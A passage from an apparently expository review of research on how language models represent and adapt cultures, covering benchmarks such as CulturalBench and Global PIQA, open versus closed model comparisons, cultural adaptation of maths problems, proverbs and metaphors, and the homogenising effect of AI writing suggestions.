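An item's expected count for a culture is the number of times it would appear if its mentions were spread across cultures in proportion to the lengths of their lists. Items at or below that count score 0. In an invented example, a model lists 100 items for each of four countries, and "mooncake" appears 12 times for China, 8 times for South Korea and never for the other two. The expected count is 5 for each country, so the distinctiveness is (12 − 5)²/5, or 9.8, for China and (8 − 5)²/5, or 1.8, for South Korea. "Mooncake" adds 9.8 to the flattening score from China to South Korea and 1.8 to the score from South Korea to China.

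In three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the strongest links were often between neighbours, such as from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. However, neighbours share customs, and the score counts an item as a sign of flattening whether the model has confused two countries or has correctly learned something that both have.

The least documented cultures in the study, including Assam and Ethiopia, had weak links to the others. Yu and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the models having little information about them. The formula also contributes, because it adds up items without adjusting for the length of each list, so a short list limits the total. A low flattening score can therefore mean that a model has too little information about a culture to confuse it with another.

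Yu and colleagues also report a bias towards Western cultures, but their results suggest a slight preference for dominant cultures rather than Western ones. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options were correct answers for other countries. Llama-3.1-8B chose the answer from a well-documented country 19% of the time, against an average of 18% for the other wrong options. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 20% and 16%. The researchers classified countries by how much data their main language has, so the well-documented group also includes Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico.

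Some studies look for cultural knowledge in individual neurons, the units that make up each layer of a model. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto et al., 2026) found that suppressing certain neurons lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but hardly changed scores on tests of general language understanding. Neurons linked to one culture also supported knowledge of related cultures. However, *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu, 2026) warns that a single neuron often mixes cultural knowledge with reactions to particular words.

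### When names and wording pass for understanding

The same confusion can arise when researchers judge what a model writes. A story about Monsieur Léon eating a croissant in the Latin Quarter looks French, but a model could produce it by adding typical French names and nouns to a generic story. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such cues contribute. They analysed 89,253 outputs, mostly stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations, from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. From the stories and reports, they extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as places, dishes, festivals and values.

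An automated judge rated, from 1 to 7, how relevant each marker was to the culture associated with each of the three languages. The culture associated with the story's own language always scored highest, by an average of 2.4 to 4.8 points. On its own, this result would suggest that the models adapt well to the language of the prompt.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to guess which language each marker came from. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The classifier was right 99.1% of the time with the original markers because they were in different languages. Its accuracy fell to 72.1% when the researchers translated the markers into English, and to 55.8% when they also replaced the names with a neutral word. Together, these changes removed about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

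The remaining advantage may reflect deeper cultural differences, although the classifier used isolated markers rather than whole stories. Some of what the researchers removed was also more than superficial, since the name of a place or festival can be a real part of a culture. The result is stronger evidence that recognising a text's origin is a poor test of understanding than it is evidence that the models lack understanding. The markers also came from only 6.6% of the stories and news reports, so the method found no cultural markers in most of the texts.

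The audit is also a reason to be cautious about the explicit–implicit gap. Questions about names and cities make up 60% of the test by Veselovsky and colleagues, and a model can answer them by associating "Turkey" with "Istanbul", even if it has learned nothing about weddings there. Steering also recovered the most on these questions. A test closer to the bridal veil example would include questions about what a bride wears on her head and what it stands for, both with and without the country's name.

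## Whether closed models do better than open ones

In the test by Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o was the only closed model, and it had some of the smallest gaps between explicit and implicit prompts. Publishing a model's weights does not change its answers, so any difference in scores between closed and open models must come from how developers build them or how researchers test them. GPT-4o's result therefore does not show that closed models know more about the world's cultures.

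A closed model and an open one usually differ in several ways. One may be larger or newer, its training text may contain more Bengali or Turkish, and its post-training may differ. Developers of closed models keep most of these details secret, so researchers can't correct for them. The service that provides access to a closed model may also add hidden instructions or filters. Scores can also reflect how well a model follows instructions, as well as what it knows about a culture. For example, GPT-3.5 beat the LLaMA models at matching clothing and food partly because it followed the answer format better.

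### Comparisons within a model family

*CulturalBench* allows fairer comparisons because it tests 29 models, including several from the same families. Its 1,696 questions are about everyday life in 45 countries and regions. In the easy version, the model picks one of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. In the hard version, the model judges each of the four answers separately as true or false and earns credit only if all four judgements are right, so guessing would score (½)⁴, or 6.25%.

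Each row of the table keeps one thing fixed. The scores are percentages.

| What stays the same | Models | Hard version | Easy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 family | 8B, 70B, 405B | 36.0, 54.6, 51.9 | 70.2, 83.2, 85.2 |
| Gemma 2 family | 9B, 27B | 41.4, 42.6 | 75.7, 78.3 |
| Aya family | 8B, 32B | 28.7, 31.2 | 64.8, 74.9 |
| Llama with 70 billion parameters | Versions 3, 3.1, 3.3 | 47.1, 54.6, 54.4 | 81.4, 83.2, 82.4 |
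| DeepSeek's base model | V3, R1 | 38.9, 57.3 | 84.3, 86.9 |

Larger models generally did better, unlike on the country maps, where Llama-8B beat Llama-70B. But while going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added almost 19 points to Llama's hard score, tripling Gemma's size added one point. Differences of less than about three points could be due to chance, including Llama's drop from 70B to 405B.

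The two DeepSeek models are the same size and share a base model, but R1 was post-trained to reason at length before answering. The test also allowed R1 to do this, while V3 had to answer immediately. Their scores on the hard version differ by 18 points, more than most of the gaps between open and closed models.

The hard version magnifies such differences. If a model judges each answer correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then

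hard score = p⁴

By this formula, V3 judged about 79% of the individual answers correctly and R1 about 87%, so the 18-point gap in their scores corresponds to a gap of about 8 percentage points in accuracy on individual answers.

OpenAI's closed models o1 (61.4%) and GPT-4o (60.5%) scored highest on the hard version, followed by the open model R1. Below these three, open and closed models were mixed. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, did about as well as the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.5%) and clearly better than GPT-4o mini (46.8%) and GPT-3.5 (34.5%). GPT-3.5's score is probably too low, because the question writers could test their drafts on it and revise them until it failed. A closed model, GPT-4o, also came first on SAGE, but SAGE's scores are too unreliable to add much evidence.

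The human baseline is 92.4%. Five people who had grown up in the relevant country checked each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. The baseline probably comes from these same people, in which case a high score was almost guaranteed. Each person also answered only about their own country, while each model had to answer about all 45.

All of these scores are now out of date, since the newest models compared are from early 2025. The newer Qwen3-32B scored 44.6% on the hard version before Zeng and colleagues trained it further. The older Llama-70B models scored higher, so newer open models are not always better.

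### Everyday knowledge in over 100 languages

*Global PIQA* (2025) is the broadest test that includes both closed and open models. More than 350 researchers wrote its questions in their own languages. The questions are about everyday physical and cultural knowledge, such as how to prepare a dish or use a household object. A 2026 revision covers 141 language varieties and has two parts.

The local part has 100 two-option questions in each language. Most groups wrote their questions by hand, and more than half the questions mention local foods, customs or other cultural details. The translated part has 103 four-option questions. Two English speakers wrote these with as few cultural references as possible, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. A model that does well on the translated part but badly on the local part probably understands the language but lacks local knowledge.

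The best open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 84.9% on the local part and 82.4% on the translated part. Some closed models exceeded 90% on both. Because the chance level is 50% in the local part and 25% in the translated part, it helps to calculate how far each score is from guessing to perfection:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Gemma's adjusted scores are 70% on the local part and 77% on the translated part. A model that scored 90% on both parts before adjustment would have adjusted scores of 80% and 87%. The best closed models are therefore at least 10 points ahead of Gemma on each part, and their lead extends beyond questions about culture.

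The researchers rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison between open and closed models. Their open models had at most 120 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware for larger ones. The closed models could also reason before they answered. The researchers left out Claude Opus, one of the stronger closed models, because testing it would have cost about $400, more than testing all the other closed models together.

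Google makes both the open Gemma models and the closed Gemini models, and its best Gemini model did best overall. The gap between open and closed models exists even within one company, which suggests that it partly reflects which models Google chooses to publish. Size may not explain all of the gap, because the open models' scores levelled off at around 30 to 40 billion parameters. However, many of the larger open models in the test were older than Gemma 4, which could also explain that levelling off.

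### Languages with little training data

On the translated part, Gemma averaged 91.0% in languages with a lot of data and 75.0% in those with little. It averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa. Since these questions avoid cultural references, most of this difference must come from language rather than culture. The original version of *Global PIQA* had only local questions, and the best model for sub-Saharan African languages scored 80.2% on it, compared with 95.6% for Western European ones.

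Closed models have the same weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every translated question correctly in English but only 32% of them in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. GPT-5.4 scored 28% in Ekpeye and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20%. A model that guessed would usually score between 17% and 33%, so these scores are not good evidence that any of the models understood the questions.

The problem is different in Malagasy and in Lingala, a language of central Africa. Models seem to understand both languages much better than they know local life. The best scores in Lingala were 92% on the translated part and 72% on the local part, and in Malagasy they were 95% and 76%. After adjusting for chance, the drop between the two parts is from 89% to 44% in Lingala and from 93% to 52% in Malagasy. However, the local questions may be harder in some languages than in others.

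A human baseline would settle that, but the researchers have one for only 12 language varieties, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 people tested in those varieties averaged 95%, and none scored below 91%. The groups that tested people may also have written their questions most carefully.

Models can score well even in languages with little text. The best model got 93% of the local questions right in both Igbo and Amharic, and each question had a culture-specific element. But a reader can work out the answers to many such questions without knowing the custom or object involved.

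Gemini 3 Pro ranks first among the 11 models on LLM Stats' *Global PIQA* leaderboard, at 93.4%. The best score in the original version was 91.7%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the newest scores come from models that are several months old. The top models' averages are close to the human average, and the remaining differences between these models are mostly in the languages with the least data.

### Naming the same items in every language

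*MAKIEval* tested which dishes, books and other items models bring up on their own, which multiple-choice tests cannot show. It had seven models write short texts in 13 languages, such as 50 words about a person from Turkey having dinner. The prompts covered 19 countries and regions and six topics, and each model answered every prompt 500 times. GPT-4o-mini then picked out the items in each text, and a program looked them up in Wikidata. This database gives each item the same number in every language, so the program could recognise a dish whether the text was in Turkish or Japanese.

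The researchers measured how specific the items were, how many different ones a model named, and how many came from the country in the prompt. They also measured consensus by comparing the lists of items that a model named for one country in two languages. Consensus is the share of all the items on the two lists that appear on both. CUNIT calculates the similarity between garments in the same way.

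If a model lists 30 Turkish dishes in English and 30 in Korean, and 10 appear on both lists, there are 50 different dishes. The consensus is therefore 10/50, or 0.2.

| Model | Average consensus |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.210 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.204 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.201 |
| Aya-8B | 0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.162 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.111 |

GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model in the table, scored slightly below an open one. The researchers also describe DeepSeek-V3 as proprietary, but its weights are public. Even the best models named mostly different items when the language changed. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed more from one another than the two Llama models did, which suggests that training affects consensus at least as much as size does.

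Consensus measures consistency, not knowledge. One set of 500 English texts about books in the United States named *To Kill a Mockingbird* 499 times. A model that named only that book in every language would have a perfect consensus of 1. The measure also penalises a model for naming many more items in one language than another. If a model names 10 dishes in Thai and 40 in English, its consensus cannot exceed 10/40, even if all the Thai dishes are on the English list.

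The researchers also tried Hausa and Yoruba, but dropped both because the open models' texts were very poor and often unrelated to the prompt. The table therefore leaves out the kind of language in which those models did worst.

### Whether regional models know their own cultures better

A Chinese developer has good reasons to train its models on Chinese text and to hire Chinese speakers to rate their answers, so one might expect those models to know East Asia best. Scores on the hard version of *CulturalBench*, again in percentages, give some evidence on this.

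| Model | Developer's country | All regions | East Asia | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 60.5 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | United States | 54.6 | 63.0 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 57.3 | 61.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 46.7 | 58.9 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 38.9 | 44.4 | 34.6 |
| Mistral Large | France | 47.6 | 52.7 | 44.6 |

The researchers conclude that Chinese and European developers have no advantage in their own regions. This holds in absolute terms, since GPT-4o beat the Chinese models on East Asia and Mistral Large on Western Europe. They attribute a score of 61.3% on East Asia to DeepSeek-V3 in their text, but the full results show that this was R1's score.

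Qwen did, however, score 12 points higher on East Asia than overall, the largest such lead among all 29 models. The lead was 8 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 4 for GPT-4o. Qwen may well be a weaker model in general that learned more about East Asia than a similar model from elsewhere would have. But East Asia has only 243 questions, so the difference between Qwen and Llama could be chance. Mistral shows no such lead on Western Europe.

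The East Asia results are also a poor measure of how well models know China, because only 59 of the region's questions are about mainland China. A smaller experiment used the 149 questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, which native speakers translated into Chinese. On the hard version, GPT-4o scored 62.4% in English and 57.0% in Chinese, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 55.7% and 52.3%. Qwen scored lower in both languages, though by only seven questions in Chinese. Asking in Chinese did not improve either model's score.

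Naous and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen2.5-72B was the best of four open models at choosing local names to fit Chinese, Japanese and Korean sentences. The comparison included no closed models, and a model can be good at continuing sentences in a language without knowing more facts about the people who speak it.

*Global PIQA* includes many open models built for a single language or region. None scored higher than Gemma 4 31B on average, but an average over all languages is an unfair test of a model built for one. The researchers have published every model's score in every language, so anyone could check whether these models score highest in the languages they were built for.

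### The gap in general ability

The best open models are now close behind closed ones in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open model with the first closed model to reach its score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

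Other estimates of the lag are similar or larger. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag may be smaller on public tests because some developers train on the questions or tune their models to do well on them. *CulturalBench* and *Global PIQA* are public, so they could make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

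The three-month lag in general ability may not apply to cultural knowledge. Developers can improve a model's mathematics and programming a great deal in post-training, but its knowledge of a wedding custom in Lingala-speaking areas has to come mostly from text about that custom. For example, o3-mini, a reasoning model built to be better at mathematics and science, scored 56.5% on the hard version of *CulturalBench*, below GPT-4o's 60.5%.

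Size also matters, because larger models retain rare facts better. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 35 times as many as Gemma 4 31B, and few people could run it on their own computers. Gemma scored lower on local questions in the revised *Global PIQA* than Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older closed model, did in the original version. The two versions have different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the small open models people can run themselves may be much more than three months behind on culture. We don't yet have cultural scores for Kimi and Ergo.

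### What open weights allow

Open weights have advantages that benchmark scores don't measure. Much of the evidence about what happens inside models comes from open ones, because researchers need access to a model's activations to add a steering vector for Turkey or block a false custom. Only the developer can run such experiments on a closed model, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A community can also train an open model further on its own texts or recordings without sending them to a company. Developers of some closed models offer further training too, but only on their own servers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. But further training does not guarantee much improvement.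 Zeng and colleagues achieved only a small gain on *CulturalBench*.

Researchers can also recheck old results on open models. This may be impossible with a closed model, because its developer can change or withdraw it at any time. For example, anyone who has saved the weights of LLaMA-13B can still run it on the bridal veil questions with a corrected example prompt and see whether its score changes.

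But most developers of open models publish less than they could. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did release its training data, along with its model's weights and code. With a model like that, researchers could count how often the training text mentions the honggaitou instead of estimating it from a Google search.

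## Rewriting maths problems, proverbs and metaphors for another culture

Cultural adaptation means rewriting a text so that its references suit readers in another culture. Unlike in a multiple-choice test, the model has to come up with a counterpart itself and make it fit the rest of the text. *Adapting Entities across Languages and Cultures* (Peskov, Hangya and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the task with a sentence translated from German: "I saw Merkel eating a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE". For American readers, Merkel could become Joe Biden, eating a Boston cream doughnut from Dunkin' Donuts on the Acela. Both pastries are filled and named after a city, and both trains are fast and slightly upmarket.

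The new sentence is easier to understand, but it makes a claim about a different person, so a journalist couldn't use it. As Hershcovich and colleagues point out, a translator can instead keep the original items and explain them, for instance by adding that Dietsch is a bakery chain. Replacing items works best when it doesn't matter exactly who or what they are, as in a maths problem about a girl who buys apples.

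### Finding the German Bill Gates

Peskov and colleagues asked five Americans and five Germans to choose counterparts from their own country for famous people and things from the other country. They read a short Wikipedia summary of each person or thing, then typed their choice into a box that suggested Wikipedia page titles.

Often there was no single right answer. People suggested Carl Benz as the German counterpart of Bill Gates because he also founded a company that shaped an industry, and Dietmar Hopp because he co-founded a large business software company. They also suggested Andreas von Bechtolsheim, a German who succeeded in Silicon Valley. Everyone agreed, however, that Bavaria is the German California. Some matches work in only one direction. Berlin is the German Washington, but no American city is, like Berlin, the capital as well as a centre of technology and film.

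The researchers also tried to find counterparts automatically. One method compared entries in Wikidata by the kinds of information they contain, and suggested Woodrow Wilson as the American Angela Merkel because both entries list a political party and a doctoral adviser. The other used word embeddings and looked for the German name closest to

Bill Gates − United States + Germany

Its top suggestions were three companies: a phone provider, an organic supermarket chain and an email service.

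Five German translators who knew American culture rated the suggestions from 1 to 5. People's choices scored highest, but averaged only between 3 ("related") and 4 ("similar"). The embedding method came next, and its five best suggestions included only 14% to 25% of the counterparts that people had chosen. The translators' ratings agreed only modestly (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a model that chooses a different counterpart from a person is not necessarily wrong.

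### A tooth fairy problem in Sicilian

Schools now use language models to adapt maths problems to other cultures. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) tested three closed models from 2025: Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose 60 English problems with many cultural references from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems. They prompted each model to act as a teacher in a named country, translate the problem and adapt it to the students' culture, but didn't specify what to change.

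Students in India got versions in Punjabi, Hindi and Bengali, those in Pakistan got versions in Sindhi and Urdu, and those in Italy got versions in Sicilian and Italian. There were 1,260 adapted problems in all. The researchers identified 309 items in the English problems, such as names, foods and places, and recorded what happened to each one in every version, which gave 6,489 outcomes.

In one problem, the tooth fairy gives Sharon $5 for her first lost tooth, $1 for each of the next three and half as much for each of the last two. In Claude's Sicilian version, the girl is called Carmela and receives euros from the "Fatina di li denti" (tooth fairy). The amounts are the same, so the answer is still 9. The table defines the five possible outcomes. The examples for "generalised" and "missing" are invented, and the others come from this problem.

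| Outcome | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | Replaced the item with a local equivalent of the same kind | "Sharon" becomes "Carmela" |
| Preserved | Kept the same item | The tooth fairy is still the tooth fairy |
| Type changed | Replaced the item with a different kind of item | The symbol "$" becomes the word "euro" |
| Generalised | Used a broader or vaguer term | "Cheesecake" becomes "cake" |
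| Missing | Left the item out | Carmela gets money, but no one gives it to her |

Claude localised items most often, GPT-4.1 preserved them most often, and Gemini had the highest rate of type changes. These tendencies appeared in all seven languages. But the difference in type changes may have little to do with culture, because a tenth of the items were currency symbols, and a model that writes "5 euro" instead of "€5" changes the type each time.

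*MET* (2026), a multilingual test of moral reasoning, compared two models for adapting its stories. Like OpenAI's later GPT-4.1, GPT-4o changed little and mostly translated directly, while the open model Qwen3-32B replaced more of the culture-specific items.

### What the models replaced

The table shows how often the three models localised or preserved different kinds of item. The remaining cases in each row had one of the other three outcomes.

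| Kind of item | Localised | Preserved | Number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal names | 96% | 4% | 1,176 |
| Currency names | 94% | 0% | 105 |
| Food | 87% | 8% | 126 |
| Clothing | 58% | 33% | 168 |
| Drinks | 52% | 41% | 105 |
| Units of measurement | 38% | 45% | 336 |
| Occupations | 30% | 52% | 210 |
| Life events, such as a wedding | 4% | 93% | 105 |
| Roles, such as "student" | 1% | 99% | 105 |

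These counts include each English item 21 times, once for every combination of model and language. The figures for food therefore come from only six mentions in the original problems.

The models usually kept weddings and students, which exist in all three countries, and replaced names and currencies, which differ. We would expect roughly this pattern from a model that had learned which roles cultures share, but also from one that simply swaps names, money and food, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

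Suchdev and Lovato think the models mostly make superficial changes. They use the educator Zaretta Hammond's framework, which distinguishes surface culture (such as food, clothes and holidays) from deep culture (such as values and beliefs about fairness, time or learning). They also describe a middle level of social norms, such as courtesy and personal space.

Their main example of a deeper assumption is the American system of school years. The models kept "third-graders", although Italian children of that age are in "terza elementare", Pakistani children in "Class 3" and Indian children in "Standard 3". Noticing this is useful for a teacher, but the difference is closer to one of vocabulary than of values.

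The tooth fairy problem is a better example, because it depends on the custom of paying children for their lost teeth, and replacing Sharon with Carmela doesn't change that. The custom exists in Italy, where a fairy or a small mouse brings the money. Elsewhere, a child might have to work out the custom before starting on the maths. The method would easily miss such assumptions because it labels the words for people and things but not the customs that connect them.

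Prices raise a similar difficulty. If a model changes $5 to 5 rupees, the arithmetic still works, but the tooth is now worth only a few US cents. The researchers labelled what kind of change a model made, not whether it was appropriate, so their labels would not show this problem.

It is also unclear how much children benefit from new names and currencies in maths problems. Suchdev and Lovato cite a 1985 study of child street vendors in Recife, Brazil, who got 98% of calculations right while making real sales at their stalls but only 37% when given the same problems on paper at school. Changing the names on a worksheet doesn't recreate a real sale, so the study is weak evidence that such changes help.

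### Egg hunts on Eid

The clearest failure in the audit involves an Easter egg hunt. In Urdu and Sindhi, models turned it into an egg-searching competition on Eid, a Muslim festival that has no such tradition. Although this is a single problem, it is good evidence that the models substituted a local holiday but kept a dominant culture's custom.

A better adaptation would replace the egg hunt with another custom that gives children something to collect and count on a holiday. In Pakistan, older relatives often give children small gifts of money on Eid, and the children in the problem could count those instead. The model would have to match the two customs by their role, as with the bridal veil and the honggaitou, and then rewrite the rest of the story.

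Common checks could miss this kind of mistake. The MET researchers translated their adapted stories back into English to look for leftovers such as American company names, and an egg hunt on Eid has no leftovers of that kind. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model judge translations in the role of a reader from the target culture, and the criteria include whether the text fits that culture's norms. But a judge that associates egg hunts with holidays in general could make the same mistake as the model it is judging.

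Suchdev and Lovato's other main example is less convincing. They report that models used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 references to currency in Bengali, although the prompt specified students in India. However, "taka" is also the ordinary Bengali word for the Indian rupee, and Indian banknotes use it in their Bengali text. Using the symbol for Bangladesh's currency would be a mistake, but the count does not separate symbols from words. Neither of the two annotators knows Bengali, so they compared the items using English translations from Google Translate and consulted colleagues about ambiguous cases.

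The same goes for a Bengali version that replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. Rabindranath Tagore, who came from Calcutta, wrote the song decades before Bangladesh existed, and it is well known in India too. The anthem may be an odd choice for a maths problem, but it doesn't show that the model adapted the problem for the wrong country.

The researchers also compared the kinds of item the models tended to replace in each language. Urdu and Sindhi had the most similar patterns, with a distance of 0.18, where 0 means identical. Italian and Sicilian were 0.23 apart, and European and South Asian languages were 0.30 to 0.39 apart. Suchdev and Lovato infer that the models have learned about regions and not just separate languages. But the prompt named the country, which could also explain why versions for the same country were similar.

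### Different names, but fewer of them

All three models produced the same type of outcome for 62.5% of the items, but the same replacement or translation for only 33.5%. In an Italian version, for example, one model might replace "Sarah" with Giulia, another with Sofia and the third with Chiara. Suchdev and Lovato conclude that choosing a model is a cultural decision, because it determines which names and places students see.

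They accept that several replacements can be equally good, as Peskov and colleagues found with Bill Gates. The comparison is also limited because the researchers collected only one version of each problem per model and language, using a setting that makes output vary from run to run. If Claude would call Sarah "Giulia" on one run and "Sofia" on the next, some of the disagreement between models is due to chance, and running each model several times would show how much.

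The loss of variety is better established. The researchers used entropy to compare the English items with the adapted ones, and average entropy fell in all 21 combinations of model and language, by 0.12 to 0.37 bits. The largest drop was for personal names, at 2.64 bits. Each bit halves the number of equally common names that would produce the same entropy, so variety fell by a factor of

2^2.64 ≈ 6

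This is like going from 30 equally common names to five.

Losing variety in currencies is harmless, because a set of problems for Pakistan should use rupees throughout. A narrow range of names is worse, because students from minority communities may never see a name like their own. The method may contribute to this problem. The model adapts each problem separately, so it can choose the most typical name every time, with no record of the names it has already used. A teacher preparing the whole set would notice the repetition. Giving the model all 60 problems at once, or a list of names to draw from, might restore much of the variety.

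### Stories from proverbs

A proverb rewritten for another culture has to keep its lesson, even if everything else changes, just as a maths problem has to keep its numbers. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) compare an Arabic proverb, "He who does not know a falcon will roast it", with the English one about not missing the water until the well runs dry. Both are about failing to value something, but the Arabic proverb uses the falcon, a symbol of prestige in Arab cultures.

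The researchers collected 414 proverbs and their translations, covering 15 languages. Four small open models wrote a short story from each original proverb and another from a translation of it. The researchers then computed an embedding for each story and measured how far the meaning had moved:

shift = 1 − cosine similarity of the two stories

A shift of 0 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The shifts were modest, and smallest for Llama and Mistral. Stories by different models were also similar, with scores between 0.78 and 0.88. Alshaalan and colleagues suggest that models represent a proverb as an abstract lesson that does not depend on language, and build a new story around it.

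If they are right, this would be direct evidence that models capture shared concepts. But the scores alone can't establish it, because the researchers didn't compare them with scores for stories about unrelated proverbs, and some embedding models give almost any two texts a similarity above 0.7. The main prompt also gave the stories a lot in common by asking for 120 to 200 words, a modern and "culturally neutral" setting, the proverb itself and a moral at the end. With a freer prompt that allowed any cultural setting, the stories shifted more, although the similarities between models fell only slightly.

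The published examples are another reason for doubt. For "Ignorance is bliss", a model wrote about an entrepreneur who learns that ignoring the risks of her AI system can have serious consequences. The Portuguese translation led to a story about an artist in Tokyo who succeeds by learning woodblock printing from his grandmother. Neither story illustrates that it can be better not to know something, and the first nearly illustrates the opposite. Yet the researchers chose this pair partly for its high similarity and present it as a case where the lesson survived.

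"More haste, less speed" worked better, as both stories fit the proverb. In one, a woman rushes to a job interview without her résumé. In the other, based on an Italian version of the proverb, a café worker succeeds by staying calm.

Alshaalan and colleagues also report that 96% of their 500 top-ranked pairs changed who acts in the story. They take this as a sign that models keep the meaning while rebuilding the narrative. However, their ranking formula rewards such changes, so the figure is weak evidence about the stories in general.

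Many of the translations are literal, which makes the test easier still. "A ignorância é uma bênção" is Portuguese for "ignorance is a blessing", so a model can treat it like the English phrase without connecting two different traditions. Matching the falcon with the well would be much stronger evidence.

*MasalBench* (2026) tests whether models can match proverbs across languages by meaning. Each of its 700 questions gives a Persian proverb and two English ones. One has a similar meaning, and the other has an unrelated meaning but may share words or images with the Persian proverb. A model that relies on wording will often choose the wrong one. The researchers left out Persian proverbs with no good English equivalent to avoid forcing a false match. But every question involves English, so the test can't show whether a model can match proverbs from two less documented cultures.

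### Metaphors for time and death

A model writing a new metaphor can choose the image, which a proverb already supplies. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, to complete English sentences such as "Time is like ...". The subjects were time, death, success, family and freedom. The prompt either named no culture or asked for a metaphor grounded in the culture of Brazil, China, India, Japan or the United States. It also told the model to avoid clichés. The model answered each prompt 20 times, producing 600 metaphors.

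To find the cultural default, the researchers compared the average embedding of the metaphors with no named culture with the average for each country. For each of the five subjects, they tested whether the default was closer to the United States than to each of the other four countries. It was clearly closer to the United States in six of the 20 comparisons and clearly closer to the other country in two. The remaining 12 showed no clear difference.

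Chang and colleagues describe this as Western defaultism, but the evidence supports only a more limited claim, that the default leans American on time and death. Four of the six results are too strong to attribute to chance, and three of those four concern death. For family, the United States did not differ clearly from any other country, and for success, the default was closer to Japan than to the United States. The test also included only one clearly Western country, so we can't tell whether the default is American or more broadly Western.

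The results for death partly reflect how repetitive the model's answers were. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death described a clay pot that breaks, so that the air inside rejoins the sky. When it named China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. If nearly every answer for a country uses the same striking image, their average can be far from the default even if the model could express other Indian or Chinese ideas about death.

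This repetition resembles the loss of variety that Veselovsky and colleagues found when prompts named a country. Naming the United States reduced variety about as much as naming China or India. Averaged over the five subjects, the distance between metaphors was 0.21 with no culture named and 0.14 for each of the three countries.

Chang and colleagues suggest that models often add local expressions to a dominant culture's way of thinking. The egg hunt on Eid fits that description, but the clay pot does not. It comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy, so the model is unlikely to have produced it by adding an Indian detail to an American metaphor. The model had learned an idea from another culture, but used it in almost every answer. No one from India judged the metaphors, so we don't know whether people there would find the clay pot a natural way to talk about death or think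 it sounded like a quotation from a textbook.

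## What writing assistants and image generators do to users' cultures

In most of the experiments so far, only researchers used what the models wrote, but the output of products ends up in people's emails, pictures and travel plans, sometimes after steps that users never see. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can harm a culture through omission, where the culture doesn't appear at all, or simplification, where only a one-dimensional version of it appears. A product's output can also rest on an assumption about the user's background, or make different users' work more alike.

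| Harm | Example | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a culture out | A travel assistant never suggests a city in West Africa | Models' outputs |
| Reducing it to a stereotype | A picture of an Australian politician includes a koala | Models' outputs |
| Presuming a user's background | An assistant suggests Korean clothes to someone with a Korean name | Models' outputs |
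| Making users' work more alike | Essays by Indians and Americans become more similar | Texts that users wrote |

### Essays by Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran the main experiment with users, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived in that country all their lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The others wrote without help.

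The instructions to GPT-4o gave the topic but no country. For the Indian participants, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure it suggested was never the one the participant wrote about.

The researchers computed an embedding for every text and compared Indian and American texts on the same topic. The average similarity between them was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with suggestions. Texts by people from the same country also became more alike with suggestions, by about the same amount in both countries.

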